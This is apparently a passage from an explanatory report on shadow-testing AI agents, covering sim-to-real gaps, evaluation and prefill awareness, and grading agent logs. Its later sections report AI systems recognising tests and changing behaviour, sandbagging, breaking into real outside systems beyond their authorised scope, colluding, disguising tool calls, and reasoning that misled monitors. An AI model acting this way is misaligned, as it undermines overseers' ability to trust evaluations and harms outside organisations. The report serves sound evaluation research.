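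Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picked up about 120 different objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For a policy trained only to pick up a tomato, the paired simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.72, and SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials to reach a given precision. For a more general policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%.

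The saving depended on one of the four starting positions in which the team had placed objects. That position was hard both in reality and in simulation. Without it, the correlation fell to about −0.05, and SureSim did no better than the real trials alone. The simulator could distinguish the hard position from the easy ones but could not predict which objects would cause trouble in the easy positions. A correlation measured on one set of cases may therefore not apply to another.

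More simulation can't make up for too few real trials, because the uncertainty in the correction remains. When the team simulated up to 50,000 extra trials, the main version of the method stopped improving after about 5,000. The shop would also have to let the candidate handle some real refunds to measure the correction, so it could use SureSim during a limited live trial but not before one.

### When a driving simulator picks the wrong car

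Ranking candidates in a simulator is safe only if the simulator's errors affect them in similar ways. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) tested two driving systems on a small real car and on its digital twin. One system steered directly from camera images, and the other used a depth sensor to locate obstacles, then planned a path around them. The study also tried two mixtures of real and simulated driving. In one, the real car drove while its software received only simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the software received the real car's sensor data with simulated objects inserted.

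| Failures, by system and course | Real | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth system, obstacles at a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

On the course with obstacles at a bend, the camera system never failed in reality and always failed in simulation, while the depth system failed half the time in reality and never in simulation. A team that relied on the simulator would have chosen the worse system for that course. On an easier course, neither system failed under any of the four conditions, so a test there would not have revealed the problem.

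To find the cause, the team gave the depth system the exact positions of the obstacles instead of letting it detect them. The system then completed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation. The real failures therefore came from errors in detecting obstacles, which the simulation did not reproduce because its depth sensor was too perfect.

The simulated car also moved inaccurately. With the same throttle, it travelled 30% further than the real one, and it turned left in a much tighter curve. Yet these large errors caused no failures when the system had exact obstacle positions, probably because its software kept correcting the steering. Developers could spend months improving the simulated steering and still miss the failures that matter.

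In the wider literature, researchers have studied how realistic simulated driving is more than whether test results carry over to the real world. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the sim-to-real gap in driving tests and found that 107 compared sensor data or what the software detected in it. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions.

Full simulation is also slow. According to Wang and colleagues, testing one driving model in the CARLA simulator takes hours, and results vary considerably from run to run. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) offers a faster method that falls between replay and simulation. The planner first makes a four-second plan from a real recorded scene. It then makes new plans from several positions around the point the human driver had reached after those four seconds, including positions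 up to two metres to either side. The team generates the camera images for these positions before the test rather than as the car drives. The final score gives most weight to the positions nearest to where the planner's first plan would have taken it. The test therefore covers recovery from small mistakes.

Across 83 planners, this score explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best open-loop method. But the closed-loop scores came from another simulator, nuPlan, not from real driving. In both tests, other cars react according to the same simple rule, so an unrealistic reaction could affect both scores and make them agree. The planners also received the exact positions of other road users, so the comparison doesn't show whether the generated camera images are realistic enough to test a system that drives from them.

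The shop could borrow the idea by preparing variations on each recorded refund case, such as one where the payment fails and another where the customer gives the wrong order number. It would then score the agent by giving the most weight to the variations closest to what the agent was likely to cause.

### Working copies of online services

A simulator for a software agent has to imitate tools and people. A language model can write the tool results, as in OpenAI's coding tests. Developers can also build a working copy of each service, a program that accepts the same requests as the real one and keeps its own database. The software company StrongDM calls its collection of such copies a "digital twin universe".

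Shadow mode blocks the agent's writes, but a working copy of the system accepts them, so later lookups reflect the agent's changes. A language model that simulates tool results has to stay consistent with all its earlier answers, which gets harder as the task gets longer.

Where the shop owns the software, the copy can be nearly perfect, because the shop can run the same program on a separate database. Engineers can't copy the friction in a robot's joints that exactly. Other companies' services are harder to copy than the shop's own software, because developers can reproduce only the behaviour they know about. Suppose the real payment service sometimes makes a payment but responds too late, and the agent tries again. If the copy recognises the repeated request and the real service doesn't, the agent passes the test and then pays real customers twice.

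Developers can measure this gap without involving the agent. They can replay the shop's past requests to the real service on the copy and compare its responses with the recorded ones. A plant compares sensor readings with its twin's predictions for the same reason. The comparison covers only requests that someone has already made, so developers would also need to try unusual ones in the provider's test account, if the provider offers one. They would have to repeat these tests whenever the provider changed its service.

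### Simulated customers built from transcripts

In the November 2026 InfoQ podcast *Simulation Can Tell You What Your Agents are Actually Doing*, Michael Stiefel and Zhou Yu discuss testing conversational agents with simulated users who have different personalities and goals and make unusual requests.

The British bank NatWest tested an AI agent on simulated customers built from records of real ones. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent, which asks customers about a suspicious payment and decides whether the case is fraud, a scam or a dispute with a seller. The bank had no labelled chats to test the agent on, so it used transcripts of phone calls. For each test case, a language model received a transcript, details of the customer and the transaction, and instructions to act as that customer.

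The simulated customer can answer new questions, so the agent doesn't have to follow the original call. However, if the agent asks something that nobody asked on the phone, the language model simulating the customer may have to invent the answer. This is a serious limitation for testing an agent whose main purpose is to ask better questions. People may also describe a theft differently in a chat window than on the phone.

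In about 3,000 simulated cases, the agent classified more accurately than the bank's old automated phone menu. The gain ranged from 20.0% to 30.6%, depending on which language model the agent used. When the bank's specialists chatted with the agent, the gain was 16.0%.

The difference suggests that the simulated customers were too easy, but other factors may have contributed. The 16.0% is an average over several rounds of testing, and Atreya and colleagues don't say which model the specialists used. The team also used the simulated conversations to improve the agent, which may have raised its simulated score, just as training in a simulator raised the robot policy's. Specialists are also not a substitute for customers who have just lost money. The paper gives no accuracy figures for real customers, so neither number shows how well the agent would do in service.

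A shop could measure the gap more directly during a limited live trial. For each real case the agent handled, the shop would build a simulated customer using only what it knew when the first message arrived. It would then run the agent again with the simulated customer and compare the two results, which would provide the paired trials that SureSim needs. The shop must keep the rest of the real conversation out of the simulation, because the customer's answers to this same agent would make the simulation look more accurate than it could be for a new case.

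### Language-model agents on plant twins

In industry, an agent can operate equipment through a digital twin. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a dissertation from the University of Stuttgart, describes a twin that gives the agent information about the plant's machines and their current state, as well as commands for operating them. Since the agent interacts only with the twin, engineers could connect those commands to a simulation first and to the plant later, without changing the agent.

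The dissertation reports that agents produced workable plans and correct commands at high rates in case studies and prototypes. It also warns that the approach depends on precise digital descriptions of the plant and that people still need to intervene in safety-critical conditions. If the twin lists an open valve as closed, an agent can send a command that is correct according to the twin but dangerous in the plant, and a test on the same twin would not reveal the mistake.

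Other agents only give advice. *AgenticTwin* (Hasan, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to explain faults that a twin has detected. The twin predicts the temperature, humidity and dew point at a weather station, and a separate program classifies faults from the differences between its predictions and the measurements. One agent then suggests a cause, another finds similar past cases, and a third recommends a repair.

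The team tested this system on real weather readings with artificial faults: sudden spikes, slow drift, frozen values and old readings in place of new ones. The agents did not control any equipment, so recorded data was suitable for testing them. They had a reference file that described the four faults with their likely causes and remedies, so the test doesn't show whether they could explain a fault missing from the file.

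Neither project provides results for the same agent on both a twin and the real equipment, as robot teams do. This omission seems to be common. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed programs that language models write for robots, laboratories and industrial controllers, and found that developers rarely measure whether a program that passes in a simulator also works in the real world.

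### Why a plant is easier to simulate than a shop

Engineers can build much of a plant's model from physical laws. At the weather station, for example, temperature and dew point determine relative humidity, and the twin can use that relationship even on a day hotter than any in its records. But no equation predicts how a customer will respond to a message that nobody has sent before.

A digital twin of a physical process can still be inaccurate. The Swedish forging furnace's twin had temperature errors of up to 70 °C at one sensor, but the engineers could compare it with the sensor's readings and had a short list of possible causes to check. If a simulated customer accepts an explanation that a real customer would reject, the shop may have no real responses to compare this with until the agent goes live.

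A plant also has a fixed set of sensors and valves, and its controller can act only through the valves. An agent with a web browser can reach pages that no developer thought to copy into the simulation. Those pages can change overnight, whereas most changes to a plant come from maintenance or gradual wear.

People may also change their behaviour because of the agent. Suppose the shop's human staff always phoned customers who reported expensive damage, and the new agent accepts a photograph instead. Once fraudsters learn this, more of them will send fake photographs. Simulated customers built from the old transcripts would not send them, because a fake photograph would not have worked on the staff. The simulator could be accurate when the shop approves the agent and become inaccurate as customers adapt to it.

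## How agents react to being tested, and tests that reached real systems

The argument for shadow-testing agents also depends on the candidate treating test inputs as it would live ones. The leaking tank's monitor does this because its calculation gives the same answer whether the reading is a second old or comes from last year's file. An AI agent reads text, which can contain clues about where it came from. The agent may recognise a test, react to a history that another model wrote, or notice an old date or a result that doesn't fit its last action. If any of these changes what the agent does, the shop's log won't show how it would behave in service.

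### Signs that a model recognises a test

Papers usually call test recognition *evaluation awareness*. It can appear in what a model writes or only in its internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured both in six open models. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences between the model's internal activations on the two kinds of prompt to get a "direction", then scored new prompts by how far the activations lay along it.

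At the best layer of each model, this score separated real chats from honesty-test questions with a ROC-AUC above 0.7. The chats and questions also differ in subject and style, which may account for some of the separation.

The models rarely mentioned a test. A judge model found no sign that they recognized one in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty questions. The mentions also did not cluster on the prompts with the most test-like activations. The correlation between mentions and test-like activations stayed below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than a random direction would give.

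Other models also rarely mention tests, at least in some settings. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found mention rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. The average rate was 2.7% when the cues came in the user's message and 0.9% when they came through a tool, which is how a refund agent gets much of its information.

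The rates can be far higher for a recent model in a different test. According to the news site Forkast, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found signs that GPT-6 Astra recognized it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's figure for the same model in simulated coding work was 9.6%. Heidari and colleagues mention an evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model referred to being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

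### When recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and carry on as usual. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises two related findings. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' statements that they are in a test have little effect on their behaviour. Nayan and colleagues found that how well a model detects tests doesn't predict whether it will act on what it detects, or how well it can control this.

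There is also good evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. The most direct evidence comes from *steering*, in which researchers add a direction like Heidari's to a model's activations while it writes. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) used steering to make models more or less likely to treat a task as a test, then measured how often they carried out harmful tasks. Steering Qwen3 away from recognition raised the rate from 20% to 42%. With another model, QwQ, steering towards recognition raised the rate instead, from 36% to 56%, perhaps because it treated the harmful task as an exercise.

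A shadow run could therefore make an agent look either safer or more dangerous than it is. But steering is crude. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering could make a model's output worse in general, and one of their models sometimes returned nothing.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a similar result from the safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

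The effect may depend on the purpose the model assigns to the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separated cases where Qwen3-32B's reasoning treated the prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions from cases where it treated the prompt as a test of its boundaries. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first group.

*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) edited the reasoning of models that had given wrong answers on purpose after reasoning about the test. Replacing that reasoning with a clean version restored correct performance in 2,402 of 2,419 samples. The keywords the team searched for include "trigger unlearning" and "capability loss", so the prompts had probably given the models a reason to do badly. The experiment shows that models can act on recognizing a test, but not how often they would without such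 a reason.

Even if a shop discards every run in which the agent mentions a test, the remaining runs can be unreliable. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to write type hints (optional labels for the data in a program) more often in what looked like tests. They then resampled the reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. One model still used the hints 7 points more often in tests than elsewhere, and a smaller model 65 points more often.

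This makes a perfect score hard to interpret. On a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, but OpenAI warns in a later addition to Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be considered alongside the findings on test recognition.

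### Reacting to another model's history

When a shop replays an old conversation, the incumbent's messages appear where the candidate's own would normally be. Researchers call such inserted text a *prefill*. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models notice it.

The researchers began with harmless questions, such as whether the model preferred indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text that argued for the opposite answer, let the model continue, and asked whether it had written everything itself. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing text that the researchers had not altered.

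The model also went back to its own preference without recognising the insertion. It did this in 28% of cases when the insertion was a complete earlier reply, as it would be in a replay. A shop that searched its log only for replies that dispute the history would miss all of these cases.

The style of the inserted text mostly affected whether Anthropic's models recognised it, and had little consistent effect on whether they went back to their own answer. Whether they went back depended mainly on whether the text contradicted their preference. Rewriting the incumbent's messages in the candidate's style might therefore hide the replay, but it would not stop the candidate from reversing the incumbent's decisions.

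Such a reversal can be useful evidence of the candidate's judgement, for example when it withdraws a $40 promise that the incumbent made wrongly. However, the candidate might never have made that promise in service, in which case the log would contain an awkward exchange that no customer would have had.

Wang and colleagues also tested longer agent runs, in which a program that reloaded stored runs had accidentally left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that it had not written the text, and removing them changed the results. Some models were also more likely to claim a successful run as their own than a failed one, so a correct answer about authorship doesn't always mean that the model recognised its own work.

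Most of these figures come from asking a model directly. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) also tells the model there is a 50% chance that researchers wrote the start of its response. An ordinary replay includes no such hint. When Wang and colleagues simply told 14 models to continue a conversation containing a replaced reply, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on it.

### Old dates and results that don't fit

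A stale date can change an agent's decision even if the agent doesn't suspect a test. Suppose a shop allows refunds for 30 days and, in September, replays a complaint from March. The agent sees that the order was delivered six months ago and refuses the refund, as it should if the complaint were new. The shop can avoid this by setting the agent's clock to the date of the record. But if the agent also reads a live system, it will find entries dated later than its clock.

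Agents may also treat such details as clues. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an internal research model that, during a test, tried to work out whether the internet it had reached was real. It noted that one reply had arrived in 0.155 seconds, too fast for the route it was using, and that a well-known public file store was missing. It also raised the possibility that the test was running in a "future-dated" copy of the world, because the date was June 2026.

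The date was correct, but a model's training data ends months before people use it, so the present can look like the future. In one of Anthropic's later simulations, a model argued that certificates on the real internet would be dated 2025, although the stated date was August 2026. An old record might look more plausible to such a model than a live one. Nobody seems to have measured how much an old date alone changes what an agent does.

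The research model concluded that it was in a sealed copy of the internet. It was on the real one.

### Models that treated real systems as part of a test

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The September assessment added a fourth incident. In each case, the model was given a hacking exercise against a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left that access open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

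Here, models mistook real systems for a test and caused harm. The usual worry about shadow testing is that an agent will recognise the test and behave better than it otherwise would.

In the incident that concerned Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the run on its own, without the context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions.

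Anthropic then edited the evidence and replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan. When signs of a real system were added, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead about 45% of the time, the same rate as without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route. In 22% of the replays with that statement, it looked for a simulated alternative.

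In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks to the models' apparent belief that their targets were simulated. By September, it regretted making such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote. The stated belief may be partly a justification for continuing, which is a problem for anyone who measures whether an agent recognizes a test by reading its reasoning.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it had a similar name to the fictional target. Anthropic replayed this run with several additions:

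| What Anthropic added | Replays in which the model accessed the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| An instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

For this model, permission mattered and further proof of reality did not. The original instructions had never listed which systems were in scope.

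A clear limit can become less effective as a run goes on. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it of the scope of its task immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the action. A test that measures only a single response right after the instructions could miss this decline.

Anthropic also gave the recorded runs to other models. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, and every other model did so more often. That may be because the others are more careful, or because Anthropic chose a run in which Mythos 5 was known to misbehave. Models may also be more likely to continue a history they wrote themselves. If so, replaying the incumbent's history would make a candidate look safer than it is. Anthropic warns that a single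 response to another model's history is not a reliable guide to how often a model would misbehave.

It therefore built simulated versions of the exercise and ran whole attempts from the start. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly treated something in the environment as fake, so it might behave better in a real setting. But after the July incidents, a shop should not dismiss a bad action in a shadow run just because the agent had called it a test, since the agent could also mistake a real customer for a test.

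The models' reasoning could also mislead monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original run, because it judged them to be permitted based on the model's talk of a simulation. When the monitor wasn't shown the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

### Why an agent is harder to isolate than a plant model

A plant can make its digital shadow one-way in hardware. A data diode can do this using an optical fibre with only a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the model's end, so no software error can send a command back. The physical switch in the EDGAR research car has the same effect. Neither makes the test less realistic up to the point where the system would act, because a monitor or controller in shadow mode only needs to receive readings.

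An agent behind a data diode couldn't look up an order, because a lookup starts with an outgoing request. Testing an agent beyond its first tool call requires tools that return results, and every connection to a tool carries data in both directions.

Even a request meant only to read data can have effects. Opening a single-use link uses it up. A search on an outside website can reveal a customer's name to whoever runs the site, and thousands of extra lookups can slow the system the incumbent uses to serve customers.

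*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, describes a much more serious failure of isolation, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate from one another, but they shared a service for fetching software. Through that limited access, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to join the attack. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and the main motive for the attack seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

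The agents also tampered with the evidence. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, they successfully disguised some tool calls as different ones, though always on a small scale. The percentage is approximate because METR had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of its analysis. If the candidate in a shadow test can alter its own log, a clean log is weak evidence that it behaved well, so the recording software should run somewhere the candidate can't reach.

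Closing an accidental connection isn't always enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses another test, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, to which the institute had deliberately given it access.

### Making the test less obvious and less dangerous

Replaying real cases removes many of the usual signs of a test, and OpenAI's judge labelled replayed GPT-5.2 chats as tests no more often than real ones. Some suspicion is also harmless. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if a test uses the same tasks as deployment, any suspicion the tasks cause will arise in both. A strange refund request that makes the agent wary in a replay would probably make it wary with a live customer.

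This works best for ordinary cases. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that whether an agent recognized a test depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was. A replayed complaint about a kettle is already plausible. To test how the agent responds to an order to send $40,000 to a new account, the shop will probably have to invent the case, and even a perfect copy of its software may not make the order look genuine.

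Strict read-only access limits the damage a candidate agent can do, and giving it a separate copy of the shop's data limits the damage further. Both make the test less realistic. When writes are blocked, the agent gets refusals or false confirmations that it wouldn't get in service. In a separate copy, the order record stays the same even after the parcel has arrived and the customer writes about it. The shop should decide how much realism to give up based on what the agent could do with its tools if it misjudged the situation.

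Some precautions barely reduce realism. The shop can list the systems that the agent may use and give it a way to stop. In one of its replays, Anthropic gave the internal research model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty. When the replay started from the moment the model's original target went down, the model used the command within four turns every time. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident had tried to give up eight times, but its stop command didn't work. The shop should keep the same instructions and command when the agent goes live, or it will have tested a more cautious agent than the one it deploys.

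## Judging the result: reference values, rare events and sample size

When the water tank's twin predicts the level a minute ahead, engineers can compare the prediction with the level sensor's reading a minute later. They can check thousands of predictions a day this way, and nobody has to decide what counts as correct. There is no such reading for a blocked refund. If the candidate proposed paying $40 and the staff refused, the shop never learns what would have happened if it had paid. It sees results only for what the incumbent did, so it needs another standard for grading the candidate's log.

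### Agreement with the incumbent

The easiest standard to obtain is what the staff decided. Suppose they handle 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases correctly. A candidate that gets all 100 right agrees with them 90 times, while one that copies all their mistakes agrees 100 times, so the worse agent gets the perfect score. In the kettle case, the candidate that found the store credit would lose a mark for refusing a refund that the incumbent should not have paid.

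*GUI-Libra* points out that a matching score can rise while an agent gets worse. Suppose a step has two valid actions and the record contains one of them. An agent that picks each half the time always acts validly but matches the record only 50% of the time. After retraining, it picks the recorded action 60% of the time and an invalid one 40%. Its score rises from 50% to 60%, while its share of valid actions falls from 100% to 60%.

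Disagreement between the candidate and the incumbent is more useful for choosing which cases to read. If the two agree on 95% of 10,000 cases, staff can review the other 500, but they will still miss every case where both misread the policy in the same way.

### Final states and fixed rules

If the candidate works on a test copy of the shop's systems, a program can compare the final database with the correct result. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) does this with simulated customers of a shop and an airline. Each customer's instructions are written so that the company's policy allows only one outcome. An agent passes if the final database matches that outcome and the agent's replies contain the required information, whatever steps it took.

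Some of the airline's customers want things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome in those tasks is an unchanged database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed about 35%.

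An agent can also reach the right state in the wrong way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, had GPT-5 check three models' *τ-bench* runs for broken rules, false statements and ignored requests. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs contained at least one of these faults. When these runs no longer counted as successes, Mistral-Large-3's success rate in the retail tasks fell from 68% to 16%, which put it behind Kimi-K2-Thinking, a model it had beaten before. The team read all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 had marked down and agreed with about 94% of the verdicts. However, the standard is strict, because a misquoted rule counts as much as a forbidden payment.

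Comparing final states also requires knowing the correct final state for each case. Yao and colleagues could specify it because they invented the customers. For real messages, someone at the shop would have to work it out.

Fixed rules, such as "never refund more than the order cost", can be checked without an answer key. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested eight such rules on a simulated support desk by inserting one fault at a time into correct runs. The rules caught every fault of four kinds but missed all faults of two others, in which the agent either looked up the order twice and never read the policy, or added an invented promise to its reply. A ninth rule, which required the steps in a set order, caught all 50 double-lookup faults, but it also flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that had passed the first eight rules.

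Rules suit hard limits such as a refund cap, but they miss violations that the people who wrote them didn't anticipate. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) studied a benchmark for agents that work with patients' records. Ghafouri edited 38 runs to remove a required check of a laboratory result before an order, and the benchmark's grader still accepted all of them.

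### Human reviewers

People can judge cases that no rule anticipated, but they are slow. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), annotators labelled every step of agents' work on long computer tasks, which took 5 to 20 hours per task.

Reviewers also disagree with each other. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), graduate students watched 931 runs by AI agents operating phones and recorded whether each had succeeded. Pairs of students gave the same answer 88.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. If the shop's reviewers disagree as often, a 2% failure rate reported by one of them may depend mostly on who read the log.

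### Language models as judges

A language model can grade thousands of runs cheaply. How well it does so depends on the question and on what it can see.

Models now judge whether an agent succeeded about as well as people do. The best model judge matched the final human verdict on 90.9% of those 931 phone runs. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge that worked through a list of specific criteria agreed with people on 97 of 100 runs.

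Other questions are harder for a model to judge. In *OSWorld-Pro*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.1 for identifying which parts of a task an agent had completed, close to a human reviewer's 95.6, but it scored 61.9 for recognising when the current part was impossible, compared with the human's 91.6. People marked 15.3% of steps as aimed at something impossible, while the model marked 9.7% without extra reasoning and 5.1% with the most reasoning. A judge with this bias could easily approve an agent that continued when it should have stopped. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that judges agreed well with people on narrow checks of coding agents, such as whether an agent had used too many resources, but struggled when the verdict depended on all of the agent's actions in a long log.

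A judge can also look competent when it is guessing. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies of correct medical runs, each with one error, such as a dose ten times too high. Six judge models graded the copies and the originals separately. The useful figure is how much more often a judge flags the faulty copy than the original. These are the results when the judges had instructions to check each step:

| What the judge saw | Gap when the error left the final answer unchanged | Gap when it changed the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
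|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the final answer | −1 point | 0 points | 54% |
| The same, plus the tool calls | 46 points | 16 points | 39% |
| The same, plus the tool results | 81 points | 68 points | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 81 points | 59 points | 6% |

The judges in the top row flagged about half of the faulty runs, but tests on correct runs showed that this was not evidence they could detect faults. Showing the judges tool results made the largest difference to false alarms. Showing them the agent's reasoning made them worse at spotting misreported medical values, as it did for Anthropic's monitor of Mythos 5.

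In shadow mode, some of the tool results logged after the first blocked write are placeholders, so the judge loses part of the evidence that helped most in Ghafouri's test.

Judge models have also had trouble detecting when agents falsely claim to have finished a task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five judge models with five sets of instructions on customer-service runs, and none exceeded a ROC-AUC of 0.65. Confident closing messages misled them. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may do better.

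A correct verdict is useful only if someone acts on it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined the automatic tests of an ordering agent that serves a Singapore coffee brand. The gate, which could fail a test conversation, passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. The judge model had detected many such problems, and its notes recorded a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. But the developers had connected the gate only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so the notes had no effect on whether a conversation passed.

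### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the shop solves all this and can grade every case perfectly. It still has to decide how much a clean log proves. If the agent fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean log 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small *p* the solution is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. It gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* clean cases, which is 3% for 100 cases. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, the shop needs about 300,000 clean cases.

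At 500 refund requests a day, collecting 300,000 cases takes 600 days. If staff spend two minutes on each case, grading takes 10,000 hours. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the shop would need about 470,000 cases in total. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a far stricter target for aviation of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing that by the rule of three would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error, or more than 300,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

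If a judge catches only half of all failures, the limit doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. Anyone who applied the rule to the coffee agent's 100 passes would have put the share of defective conversations at 3% or less, even though the gate couldn't detect most defects. False alarms add work. A judge that flags 7% of correct runs, as Ghafouri's did with tool results, would send about 21,000 of the 300,000 runs back to the staff.

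The sample size should be the number of cases, not the number of steps. If each refund takes 50 steps, 6,000 refunds provide 300,000 steps, but the steps within a run share a customer, a policy and everything the agent has concluded so far. An agent that misreads the order date at step 3 may get the next 47 steps wrong for the same reason, and that is one failure. Counting steps would gain nothing even if they were independent. With no failures in 300,000 steps, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 100,000 per step, which is 1 in 2,000 per 50-step refund. Applying the rule directly to 6,000 clean refunds gives the same limit.

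Whole cases can also be related. A thousand complaints about one faulty batch of kettles test the agent on little more than one problem. Ghafouri therefore calculated margins of error by resampling whole tasks, keeping all the runs of each task together.

### What the record leaves out

The limit applies only to cases like those in the record, and some situations are missing because the incumbent avoided them. Suppose the staff always passed claims above $500 to a manager, and the candidate would settle them itself. These claims make up 5% of cases, and the candidate handles 98% of the others correctly. Because the record has no results for settling large claims directly, the shop can only say that the overall success rate would be between 93.1% and 98.1%. *agent-risk* (2026), a paper on assessing changes to agents from their logs, makes the general point that when old and new behaviour don't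 overlap, the data give only a set of possible answers. Even a small change can make predictions from logs inaccurate. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent told about an oversight gate aborted more often than replay of the earlier logs had predicted.

A firm could broaden its records by having the incumbent try a wider range of actions. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) recommends considering this when the firm doesn't yet know which candidates it will want to test, but notes that the incumbent is serving real users while it does so. The shop, for example, would have to pay some doubtful claims on purpose.

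Other cases will arise only because the new agent is more capable. If customers discover that it can rebook a delivery or dispute a charge with the courier, they will start asking it to.

Plants also have few rare events to test against. A detector that caught all six real choke blockages in the Petrobras collection could still miss up to 39% of such blockages, at the same 95% confidence. The National Academies list validation outside observed conditions as an area that needs research. But a monitor that misses a blockage leaves the well no worse off than it would be without one, whereas the refund agent causes its own failures.

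### Adding the missing cases

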